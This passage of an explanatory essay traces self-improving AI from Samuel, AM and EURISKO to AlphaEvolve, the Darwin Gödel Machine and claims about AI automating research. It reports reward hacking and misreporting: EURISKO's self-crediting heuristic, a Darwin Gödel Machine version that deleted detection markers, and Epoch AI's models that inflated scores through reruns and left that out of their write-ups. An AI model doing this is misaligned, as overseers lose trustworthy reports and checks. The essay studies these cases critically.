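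Samuel's program was also far from open-ended self-improvement. It could not invent features, and if two features were valuable only in combination, its weighted sum could not reflect this unless Samuel added the combination as a feature. His method for adjusting the weights never changed, so the program got better at checkers but not at learning. In a 1966 survey that Dreyfus quotes, Ray Solomonoff found that self-improvement in learning programs generally was "quite limited", and that nobody knew which heuristics were needed to find new ones.

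### A model that misdescribes its own method

A language model later turned out to have a skill it could not describe. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They identified groups of internal signals that affected the answer, and tested their interpretation by suppressing or changing some of these groups. One path through the model estimated the sum, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

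The model had presumably learned to add by practicing on sums in its training data, and to explain addition by reading people's explanations. Nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method. This supports Dreyfus's view that competence does not depend on the rules people would give if asked, and that interviews are a poor way to discover how a skill works. It also counts against the idea that digital computers cannot have such skills, since the model ran on ordinary digital hardware. The researchers could also partly work out the model's method from outside, as Biederman and Shiffrar had with the chick sexers.

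The mismatch is a practical problem for self-improvement. If a programmer asked this model to make its addition more reliable by revising its stated procedure, the model might improve the instructions for carrying digits, which it was not using. This problem did not arise with TEIRESIAS, because the rules it displayed were the rules MYCIN ran. A learned model can still improve through further training, which changes the weights directly and does not require an accurate description of how the model adds.

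### Choosing the next experiment

A program meant to speed up research on its own successors has to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount of computation. Dreyfus expected this kind of skill to resist programming. There is no obvious limit to the facts that might be relevant, and experienced researchers often cannot fully explain their choices.

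Models did worse than people on one test of this skill in August 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human experts and 50 percent for guessing. The researchers' judgments had often conflicted at first. The team had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. The discussion helped, which suggests that people can put at least some of their taste into words, though some of the researchers may simply have given way to colleagues.

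Baig and colleagues scored models on their agreement with researchers, not on how the experiments turned out, so a model could lose points for choosing a productive experiment that the researchers had underrated.

The models that Gong and colleagues trained are better evidence about Dreyfus's argument. They count against his conclusion that digital computers cannot match people where judgment matters. They fit his criticism of rules better, because they learned from examples of past decisions and not from principles that editors had written down. However, language models also reason at length in words, and Fable 5's score on *TASTE* rose from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort. So explicit reasoning probably contributes to their taste, as counting out alternatives contributes to a chess player's judgment.

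In both studies, people had also decided what counted as a good choice, so the models did not have to determine what was worth improving. A program that must set its own research goals has a harder time escaping Dreyfus's regress, because it cannot use a score to choose among goals until a person or an earlier process has determined what the score should reward.

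## Why did changes to symbolic programs usually break them?

Samuel's checkers program learned mainly by adjusting 16 numbers, and a small adjustment usually had a small effect on its play. AM and EURISKO made their discoveries by editing pieces of program text, where a small edit can completely change what the program does. Many of AM's edits still produced good mathematics. But when Lenat applied the same method to heuristics, nearly every edit made them worse. A program that improves its own rules has to edit heuristics in this way.

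### How AM chose its work

Lenat's program AM (1976) started with 115 simple concepts, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. It stored each concept as a frame, a record with labeled slots for properties such as its definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Most slots were blank at first, and all AM did was fill them in. In doing so it sometimes created a new concept, which had blank slots of its own.

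AM kept a list of possible tasks, called the agenda. A typical task was to fill in examples of prime numbers. The heuristic that proposed a task also supplied reasons for it and rated each reason from 0 to 1,000. AM then combined these ratings (*R*₁, *R*₂ and so on) with the worth of the action (*A*), the slot (*S*) and the concept (*C*):

*priority* = (√(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*S* + 0.5*C*)

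The first factor could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task of checking the examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, and the worths are 100, 700 and 800. Its priority is 0.648 × 630, or 408. AM always chose the task with the highest priority and used that priority to set the time limit, here about 41 seconds. Lenat wrote the formula as a first guess and expected to change it, but his experiments suggested that its exact form made little difference.

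### From equal lists to numbers

AM's route to numbers began with a test for whether two lists are equal. AM ran the test on random pairs of lists to find examples, and only 2 of 244 pairs passed. If a test succeeded occasionally but less than about 5 percent of the time, one heuristic proposed looking for a more general version, because a slightly looser test might be more interesting.

The definition of equality was a short piece of code in LISP, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. In plain English, it comes to this:

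*Two lists are equal if both are empty. They are also equal if neither is empty, their first elements are equal, and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other.*

AM deleted the comparison of the first elements. The new test checks whether two lists have the same length, by removing one element from each at a time until a list is empty. It accepts (a b c) and (x y z), which run out together, and rejects (a b c) and (x y).

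AM then used an operation called CANONIZE, which takes a strict test and a looser one. It searches for a way to rewrite objects so that two of them pass the looser test exactly when their rewritten versions pass the strict one. Here the strict test was whether two lists are equal, and the looser one was whether they have the same length. Replacing every element with the symbol T works, because both (a b c) and (x y z) become (T T T), which can stand for the number 3. Lenat named the concept of these all-T lists "Numbers".

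Once AM had numbers, it could restrict its existing operations to them. Putting two Ts together with three Ts, for instance, is addition. AM also found multiplication and inverted it to get an operation that lists a number's divisors. It then used a heuristic for examining inputs that give extreme results, and defined four concepts, for numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. Later, AM restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove any of its conjectures.

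Haase pointed out that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts and the divisors operation five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought defining numbers and primes mattered more, because those definitions gave AM something narrower to study.

### Why the same edits ruined heuristics

Lenat later concluded that AM had really been exploring short LISP programs, not mathematics. McCarthy had based LISP on mathematical ideas about functions, so many basic concepts have very short definitions in it, and a small edit to one often produces the definition of another. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both checks, it got the definition of a list of lists.

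This advantage did not last. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the new definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits produced fewer useful results. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM seemed at the time to be limited by a lack of good heuristics for the new fields it had reached. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more field for the program to explore, and Lenat began work on this in 1976.

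Lenat found that the edits "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". Heuristics had no special relationship with LISP. AM had stored each one as two large pieces of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, many of them more than a page long. The conditions could include any LISP test that ran quickly and had no side effects, such as whether it was Tuesday. He had already admitted in 1976 that this freedom made it hard for AM to analyze its own heuristics, which he had not foreseen it would need to do.

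*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of how a reasonable edit can ruin a rule. An expert system for chemical spills has three rules, which recommend lime for sulfuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. When the lime runs out, someone replaces it with lye in all three. The rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because the lime only had to neutralize those acids. The rule for sulfuric acid fails, because with that acid lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, while lye forms a soluble one.

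The three rules look alike, and nothing in their text shows that one of them will fail. A program could make the right substitution if each rule included its justification, which MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also lacked. Lenat notes that experts rarely state such justifications, which makes them hard to collect.

### Cutting heuristics into smaller pieces

To solve this in EURISKO, Lenat created a new language for heuristics that replaced the two large pieces of code with dozens of slots. One slot held a quick check of whether a heuristic might be relevant, and another held a slower, more careful one. Others held conjectures to make, concepts to define or messages to print at the end. Lenat found many of these slots by looking for recurring code. For example, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for that and removed the printing commands from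 the rest of the code.

The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. A rough calculation shows why this could make such a difference. Suppose an edit changes one line, and each other line in the piece has a 5 percent chance of depending on what that line used to do. The chance that the edit breaks nothing else in a piece of *n* lines is 0.95^(*n*−1), which is about 90 percent for 3 lines and 5 percent for 60. The calculation leaves out connections between slots, but EURISKO also had a description of each kind of slot. For slots that defined new concepts, the description included roughly what the code should look like and how long it should take to run.

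The new language worked considerably better. In mathematics, EURISKO began with about 200 concepts and considered another 1,000 in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of the new concepts as interesting, and Lenat agreed after inspecting them. They included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute a function's inverse before using the inverse even once. But EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, perhaps because mathematicians had already explored both thoroughly.

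EURISKO could also learn from a bad edit to a heuristic. It once replaced AND with OR in the quick relevance check of a successful heuristic. The new version passed the check much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One surviving rule was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. This improved how the program edited heuristics, though it ruled out only one type of bad edit.

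Edits to ordinary LISP code still mostly failed. EURISKO found that EQ, a fast test for whether two things are the same object, was a special case of EQUAL, a slower test for whether they have the same contents. It then tried swapping the two in its own code. Most replacements of EQUAL with EQ caused bugs, and most replacements of EQ with EQUAL were useless, but a few changes improved the program. Lenat reports that EURISKO succeeded at automatic programming only with functions that someone had already divided into slots. He compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset.

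Heuristics that could edit the program could also inflate their own scores. One of the first that EURISKO created quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He struggled to prevent this kind of edit, because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. The edit had not broken the heuristic in the usual sense, but EURISKO's measure of success was wrong.

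### New concepts must also be easy to edit

Ken Haase, who reimplemented much of AM and EURISKO at MIT, thought Lenat's explanation was correct but incomplete. The concepts a program adds become part of what its later edits have to work on, so a good starting notation is not enough. Each round of discovery also has to produce concepts that are as easy to work with as the previous ones. If each round's success rate were 80 percent of the previous round's, the rate after ten rounds would be about a tenth of its original level.

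CANONIZE failed this requirement the first time AM used it. Haase explains that it could recognize only a few simple relationships between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order. It produced bags of identical Ts, among which it could find no further relationships of this kind. AM therefore used CANONIZE to get from lists to numbers, the step that seemed most impressive, and never used it again.

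Haase's program, Cyrano, had a more general version. It represented the number five as the class of all lists with five elements, and operations on lists carried over to these classes. Joining lists, for example, became addition. Because the program could already analyze objects of this kind, it should in principle have been able to group the new classes again, for example by their remainders after division.

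An early prototype of Cyrano reproduced about half of AM's reported results. But in 1987 Haase still had no good way to choose among the concepts that the improved version could generate, and could only speculate about methods. His way around AM's dead end led back to the combinatorial explosion. He expected that any such program would eventually have to study and modify its own search, because heuristics that suited the original concepts would become less effective as the vocabulary grew.

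### Random edits to ordinary programs

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, had tried something much simpler at IBM in the summer of 1957. His learning program wrote programs of 64 instructions for an imaginary computer called Herman, and a part called the teacher checked their answers. One task was to compare two bits and store a 1 only if both were 1. After each success, the learner raised its scores for the individual instructions it had used, which made them more likely to appear in later attempts.

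This worked on a few extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as picking programs at random. In January 1958, the Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quoted Friedberg as dissatisfied with how the machine had succeeded. He thought he was about as close to his ultimate goal as the person who first noticed paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

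In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) describe an improved version. They found that it could help to score individual instructions, and that it helped to divide a problem into parts and tackle them in order of difficulty. Even so, the machine that used the scores was slightly slower than chance. Scoring instructions individually is difficult because an instruction may be useful only in combination with others. For example, storing a bit in location 5 achieves nothing unless a later instruction reads it. A score for the storing instruction alone combines results from programs in which it was essential and programs in which it was harmful.

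Genetic programming, which John Koza developed into a major field in the late 1980s and early 1990s, scores whole programs instead. It starts with a population of random programs, keeps the more successful ones, and makes new programs by swapping parts between them. Koza used LISP because its programs have a tree structure, so swapping two branches normally produces another program that can run. A useful group of instructions can then spread as a unit. Genetic programming has produced good circuit designs and formulas, but mostly for problems where a nearly correct program scores better than a poor one.

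Random edits break programs less often than Lenat's experience suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues took 22 programs, from sorting routines to web servers, and copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements or machine instructions. They edited only code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8 percent of the single edits left a program that still passed all its tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

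Tests that missed the damage probably explain only part of the result. The figure was still about 27 percent for four sorting programs whose tests covered all their code. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten had changed internal values that did not matter, and others did redundant work.

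These results do not contradict Lenat's, because the two measured different things. Schulte and colleagues counted an edit as harmless if the program still did its job. Lenat wanted new heuristics that were useful in their own right, so he would have considered one useless if it merely repeated an old one. A third of all random edits can leave a program working even if hardly any of them improve it.

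Harmless edits can still be useful starting points for further changes. If 36.8 percent of edits are harmless, the chance that ten random edits in a row are all harmless is about 1 in 22,000. A program that tests each edit and keeps only the harmless ones would need about 27 attempts to collect ten. Schulte and colleagues used this method to accumulate as many as 250 edits in a sorting program that still worked. In another experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug.

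All this depends on good tests. GenProg, a program that used genetic programming to repair software, appeared to fix 55 of 105 real bugs in a 2012 study. Zichao Qi and colleagues reexamined its repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Most of the repairs passed the tests by removing functionality from the software. A program that edits itself could lose an ability in the same way, without any sign that something is wrong.

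### Small steps in a learned model

Training a neural network avoids much of this difficulty, because a network can change by very small amounts. The training program computes a gradient, which states how quickly the error would rise or fall with a change in each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

*new weight* = *old weight* − *step size* × *gradient*

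Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its error is (*w* − 3)². If *w* is 0, the error is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The gradient gives the right direction, so there is no need to try alternatives. Even for a model with billions of weights, computing the whole gradient takes only a few times as long as computing the error once. There is no comparable shortcut for choosing among 4,000 possible edits to a program's rules, because a clause can't be changed by a small amount the way a weight can.

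But the steps have to be small. With a step size of 1.1 in the same example, the weight jumps to 6.6 and the error rises to 12.96. A tiny change in the weights can also have a large effect when a model has to choose between nearly tied options. If it gives "increase" a probability of 50.1 percent and "decrease" 49.9 percent, a slight change can reverse its answer, and everything it writes afterwards may depend on that word. Some weights also matter far more than others. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that setting one of a language model's billions of weights to zero could make it produce nonsense.

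Smooth progress on the training data also does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The training error had presumably fallen in the usual way. A learned model thus has a problem similar to EURISKO's, since a change that improves the score can damage something the score does not measure.

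Gradients also don't help with many of the changes a self-improving AI system might make. Its training procedure, tools and network design are all defined in ordinary code, so improving them still means editing that code.

### Edits proposed by language models

An experiment with EURISKO had already suggested that informed edits could do much better than random ones. In Lenat's simulation of evolving animals, random mutation led to almost no progress, but progress was rapid when heuristics chose the mutations. The heuristics recorded which changes had worked well together and made those combinations more likely in future. A single new animal might then have thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears, all of which help in the cold. But the heuristics could work only after somebody had described the animals in terms of such features.

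In 2025, two systems used language models to make informed edits to ordinary code. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, starts with a working program and an automatic way to score it. A language model reads the program along with earlier attempts and their scores, then suggests changes. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, stores it if it does well, and bases further suggestions on the stored programs. This is similar to genetic programming, except that the model can take the code's purpose into account.

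AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another edit made an important part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Gemini models proposed the edits, so this was a small case of a system speeding up the development of its successor.

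The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, was a programming assistant that edited its own code. It consisted of a language model and Python code that controlled how the model did its work, such as how it opened and changed files. In each round, the system chose an earlier version of the assistant, used that version's records to look for a weakness, and had it modify its own code. The system kept any new version that could still edit programs, even if it didn't have the best score so far, because a mediocre version might lead to a better one later.

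After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Useful changes included better tools for editing files and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. The system did less well when the researchers kept the assistant that made the edits from improving. This suggests that earlier gains helped to produce later ones, the effect Lenat had hoped for. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

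These systems show that a program can improve ordinary code without first dividing it into something like EURISKO's slots. The slots identified what each piece of code was supposed to do. A language model can often infer this from the code itself, because it has learned from vast amounts of code and from people's explanations of it. So the main fault in the earlier experiments was probably their blind edits, not their use of programs made of text. The newer systems also had much faster computers and better tests, which may explain some of their success. However, AlphaEvolve did worse when its language model received less information about the problem, which supports the view that blind edits were the main fault.

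This knowledge came from a learned model, so the results do not show that AM or EURISKO could have acquired it by editing symbolic rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did not change its language model's weights or the procedure for choosing which versions to develop. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues built a system that could change its own procedure for proposing edits. It added features such as a memory of earlier attempts, and some of these improvements carried over to other kinds of task.

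The Darwin Gödel Machine also had EURISKO's problem with false credit. In one experiment, the researchers gave it the task of stopping the assistant from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' code used to detect these false reports. The researchers noticed because the system had kept a record of every change and they could read the code.

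## Were the programs learning, or only labelled that way?

The names in a program can mislead people as much as its scores can. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher then at MIT (not the John McDermott who worked on XCON), thought researchers in his field constantly fooled themselves with such names.

### Calling it G0034

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what the program is supposed to show. A programmer who writes payroll software can safely call a routine COMPUTE-TAX, because people know what computing tax involves and can check the result, but nobody in 1976 knew what a program would have to do to understand a sentence. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, the sort of meaningless name LISP can generate automatically, and then trying to convince somebody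 that G0034 performs part of understanding. He also accepted names that describe the mechanism, and thought the General Problem Solver should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

The same test works on facts. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by connecting the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. In a passage quoted in *Truly Part of You*, McDermott suggests renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 to see whether the programmer "still admires his system". The program then has only a link from HAPPINESS to G1073, and the link's usefulness depends on what the rest of the code does with such links.

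McDermott also objected to the idea that the parts of a program would work together well if they could communicate in natural language. English leaves a lot for the listener to work out. Paine (2009) recounts one of McDermott's examples, a barn that burned down and was rebuilt, in a blog post also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A program has to decide whether that is one barn or two before it can store anything about it.

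Lenat took care that EURISKO stored different meanings of a statement separately. He lists six possible meanings of the statement that the size of ships is large, including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the program's records about ships take up a lot of memory. A reflective program especially needs this precaution, because otherwise it may confuse facts about ships with facts about its own files.

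McDermott also criticized papers about unfinished programs that describe the faults of version I as if that were as good as having written version II, which discourages other people from working on the problem. Paine notes that McDermott admitted to all the faults he criticized. Lenat did better than most by this standard. Haase considered it new in AI that Lenat had gone back to AM's failures and built another program to deal with them.

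In most programs, a wishful name misleads only people, but in a self-improving program the quantity it labels may also guide the program's next changes. EURISKO's Worth slot, which the self-crediting heuristic inflated, influenced what the program did next. The slot would have behaved the same way if it had been called G0035, but anyone reading the output would have had to ask what its number measured.

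### Ritchie and Hanna's questions about AM

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), the British researchers Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM had actually operated. They complained that much AI research consisted of building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so other researchers had little to build on. They used AM as their example because it performed impressively but its techniques were obscure.

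Lenat drafted answers to their detailed points in 1982, before their paper appeared:

| Point at issue | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| How AM handled the heuristics that suggested new tasks | AM kept them in one big list and ran them all when the best task on the agenda had too low a priority. Their location in the program had changed from month to month. |
| Where the heuristics for judging interest belonged | Ritchie and Hanna had proposed a better place, and Lenat wished he had thought of it. |
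| How a rule could depend on other rules having already failed | AM ran the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed trace of its work on the task. |
| Whether AM blended rules together | The program often combined about three of the printed rules in one large piece of code. In that sense it had about 150 rules, not 243. |
| What Lenat had meant by a "hack" | He had meant knowledge about writing LISP code, not special code for mathematics. |
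| Whether the thesis had described the control mechanism properly | It had, but it had not described some of the rules in enough detail. |

Lenat strongly agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general message, though he wished they had dissected somebody else's program. He conceded some sloppiness and said that looking over the old code sent shivers down his spine. But he argued that the thesis could not have been too unclear, because Ritchie and Hanna had guessed many of the details correctly.

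The number of rules matters because the printed heuristics look like separate pieces of advice. If the program ran three of them as one block of code, nobody could simply remove one to find out how much it contributed.

The passages that Ritchie and Hanna found obscure were about writing and testing tiny LISP programs. In his answer about hacks, Lenat called this a fundamental source of AM's power, although his thesis had presented AM mainly as a search guided by heuristics. Lenat and Brown's published reply gave the close relationship between LISP and mathematics as the main reason for AM's success. Ritchie and Hanna were therefore right that the original description had obscured something essential, but AM's results were real.

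Even this new explanation was untested. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Tom Dietterich (1987), a computer scientist at Oregon State University, counted three explanations Lenat had given over the years for AM's success and failure. They emphasized its heuristics, the way it represented concepts, and its lack of common knowledge. Dietterich suspected instead that AM's operations for creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that the program needed little guidance, and that it hardly ever used mutations.

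Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, applied a set of operators by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations, without editing the definitions of the starting concepts. His result makes AM's rediscovery of arithmetic weaker evidence for the quality of its heuristics. It does not show that AM worked in the same way, because Shen may have chosen his operators knowing what AM had found. Running AM with its heuristics switched off would have been a more direct test. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done such follow-up experiments.

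### Who discovered numbers?

Lenat, not AM, named the class of all-T lists "Numbers". Haase called it BAGS-OF-Ts. He objected that AM had, for example, only a particular list of five Ts, not the concept of all lists with five elements. Lenat supplied the connection between that list and the number five.

If Lenat had named the class G0034, AM could still have joined two of its lists into a longer one and picked out the lengths with exactly two divisors. These operations are arithmetic whatever the lists are called, so much of the achievement survives McDermott's test. But the class's actual name also suggests that AM could have gone on to analyze its numbers as a mathematician would, and the limits of CANONIZE prevented that.

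This example also shows that a suggestive name can be useful, because it works as a hypothesis. If the lists called "Numbers" really behave like numbers, some of them should behave like primes, and AM found that they did. The name also suggests further tests that AM would have failed. The name "G0034" would not have suggested either kind of test.

Haase defended words such as "concept" and "experiment" as loose descriptions of a program's task. He said researchers did not believe their programs had concepts in the full sense, though he admitted that this left them "floating over the pit" of McDermott's criticism. The defense is reasonable if somebody then tests whether the words fit. But "self-improving" is difficult to test, and people may act on the label long before anyone has done so.

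### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success is harder to attribute to labelling, because it came in a contest against people who had not helped build the program. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat used it to prepare for the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a science fiction war game. Players designed fleets of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Each ship involved about 50 factors, such as armor, fuel and engines.

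Lenat supplied 146 concepts from the game, and EURISKO ran about 10,000 simulated battles, adjusting its fleets after each one. Its changes were random at first. Later it identified patterns, such as more armor being better, and turned them into heuristics. It also found that ships could easily carry enough armor to withstand energy guns, so it lowered the guns' worth from 500 to 100.

Most of the other contestants had about 20 agile, lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 of its 20 ships. Most opponents surrendered within a few minutes.

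The organizers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again. According to Lenat, they then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

Lenat estimated the credit for the first victory at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". EURISKO ran overnight, and in the morning he read its results, encouraged the most promising conjectures and removed mistakes. He thought EURISKO would eventually have corrected the mistakes itself, but only after wasting a lot of time. He also believed that neither could have won alone. To measure the split, he would have needed to run EURISKO once without helping it, and to design a fleet himself using only the battle simulator.

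EURISKO kept a partial record of who had done what. Each concept had a slot for its creator, which held Lenat's name if he had supplied the concept and a heuristic's name if EURISKO had created it. But the slot did not record who decided to keep the concept, and choosing which concepts to keep was a large part of Lenat's contribution. The program could also falsify the record, as the self-crediting heuristic showed.

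EURISKO clearly learned something about Traveller, and unlike PRODIGY, it learned more than people had given it. The battles led to design rules that EURISKO lacked at the start, and Lenat, who had never played the game, probably lacked most of them too. The second victory suggests that some of these rules were general enough to work in a changed game. But the wins are only weak evidence that EURISKO had become better at learning, which open-ended self-improvement would require.

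### Evidence that could replace the label

Someone who claims that a program improves itself can start by describing in neutral terms what the program does. EURISKO, for example, copied a record, changed one of its slots, ran the result and adjusted some scores. Readers also need an account of everything people did, including which results they deleted, which runs they restarted and which successes they chose to publish. Finally, the original and changed programs should attempt tasks that nobody used during development, with the same computing time.

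A program that does better after a change has improved, but it may not have become better at improving. To test that, researchers could have the original and changed programs study an unfamiliar subject for the same length of time and compare how much each gains. They would have to repeat the test with the next version, because a program might speed up its learning once and go no further. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper did part of this by keeping the editing assistant fixed for comparison.

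### What does it mean for Claude to lead research?

AI companies now make claims about self-improvement that depend heavily on word choice. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026) kept the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

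McDermott might have restated the claim as "Anthropic's models put 26 percent of the work in category G0034". The figure depends on what qualifies for the category, whether people would agree with the ratings, and how Anthropic weighs different pieces of work. If a hundred routine experiments count for more than one decision about what to train, Claude could lead a large share of the work while people still make every important choice.

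A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, if Claude makes experiments easier to run, Anthropic may run many that would not have been worth a researcher's time. Claude's share of the work would then rise much faster than the value of what it does. A breakdown by task would help, and Epoch AI, a research group, has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it.

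The category is loose, so the increase since February is more informative than the 26 percent itself, provided that Anthropic rated the work the same way in both months.

Outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mostly because it helped human researchers. AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

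This estimate and Anthropic's percentage measure different things. If people at Anthropic did as much work as before and Claude's 26 percent share were added to it, the total would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times the previous amount. If research is going twice as fast, much of the gain must come from somewhere else, most likely from AI's help with work that people lead.

METR's estimate is better evidence than a label because it comes from outsiders and concerns results, but other outsiders cannot fully check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations ongoing access to its internal data.

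Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's findings that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That may be right, but a single doubling would also be consistent with a gain that soon levels off, and only further measurements can show which it is.

### Write-ups that oversold the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that compared what models achieved with what they reported. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training technique. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

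On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took and excluded improvements outside the task. The method also seemed to copy existing ones. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. The results of such runs vary by chance, so the best one makes the method look better than it is. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. Both models' reasoning included the point that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

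The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and the write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Few of the statements were false, but a reader would have thought the invention was a success. Epoch AI discovered the problem by checking the runs and the models' reasoning, much as Ritchie and Hanna had compared Lenat's general description of AM with its rules.

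AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, but they are well placed to notice when an impressive write-up contains little new.

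Epoch AI also tried newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all but still did not match the original method. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but the record of its work showed that it had searched the starting code for that name and built its method from a partial reimplementation.

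## What was the frame problem, and was it solved?

One remedy for vague labels is to write a program's knowledge in formal logic, where every statement has an exact meaning and anyone can check what follows from it. McCarthy had recommended this since the 1950s. When he and Patrick Hayes, another AI researcher, worked out the details, they found it surprisingly hard to state in logic that most things stay the same.

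### Looking up a telephone number

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan achieves its goal. Their notation, the situation calculus, has three main parts:

- A **situation** is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could describe a situation completely, so the program has only some facts about it.
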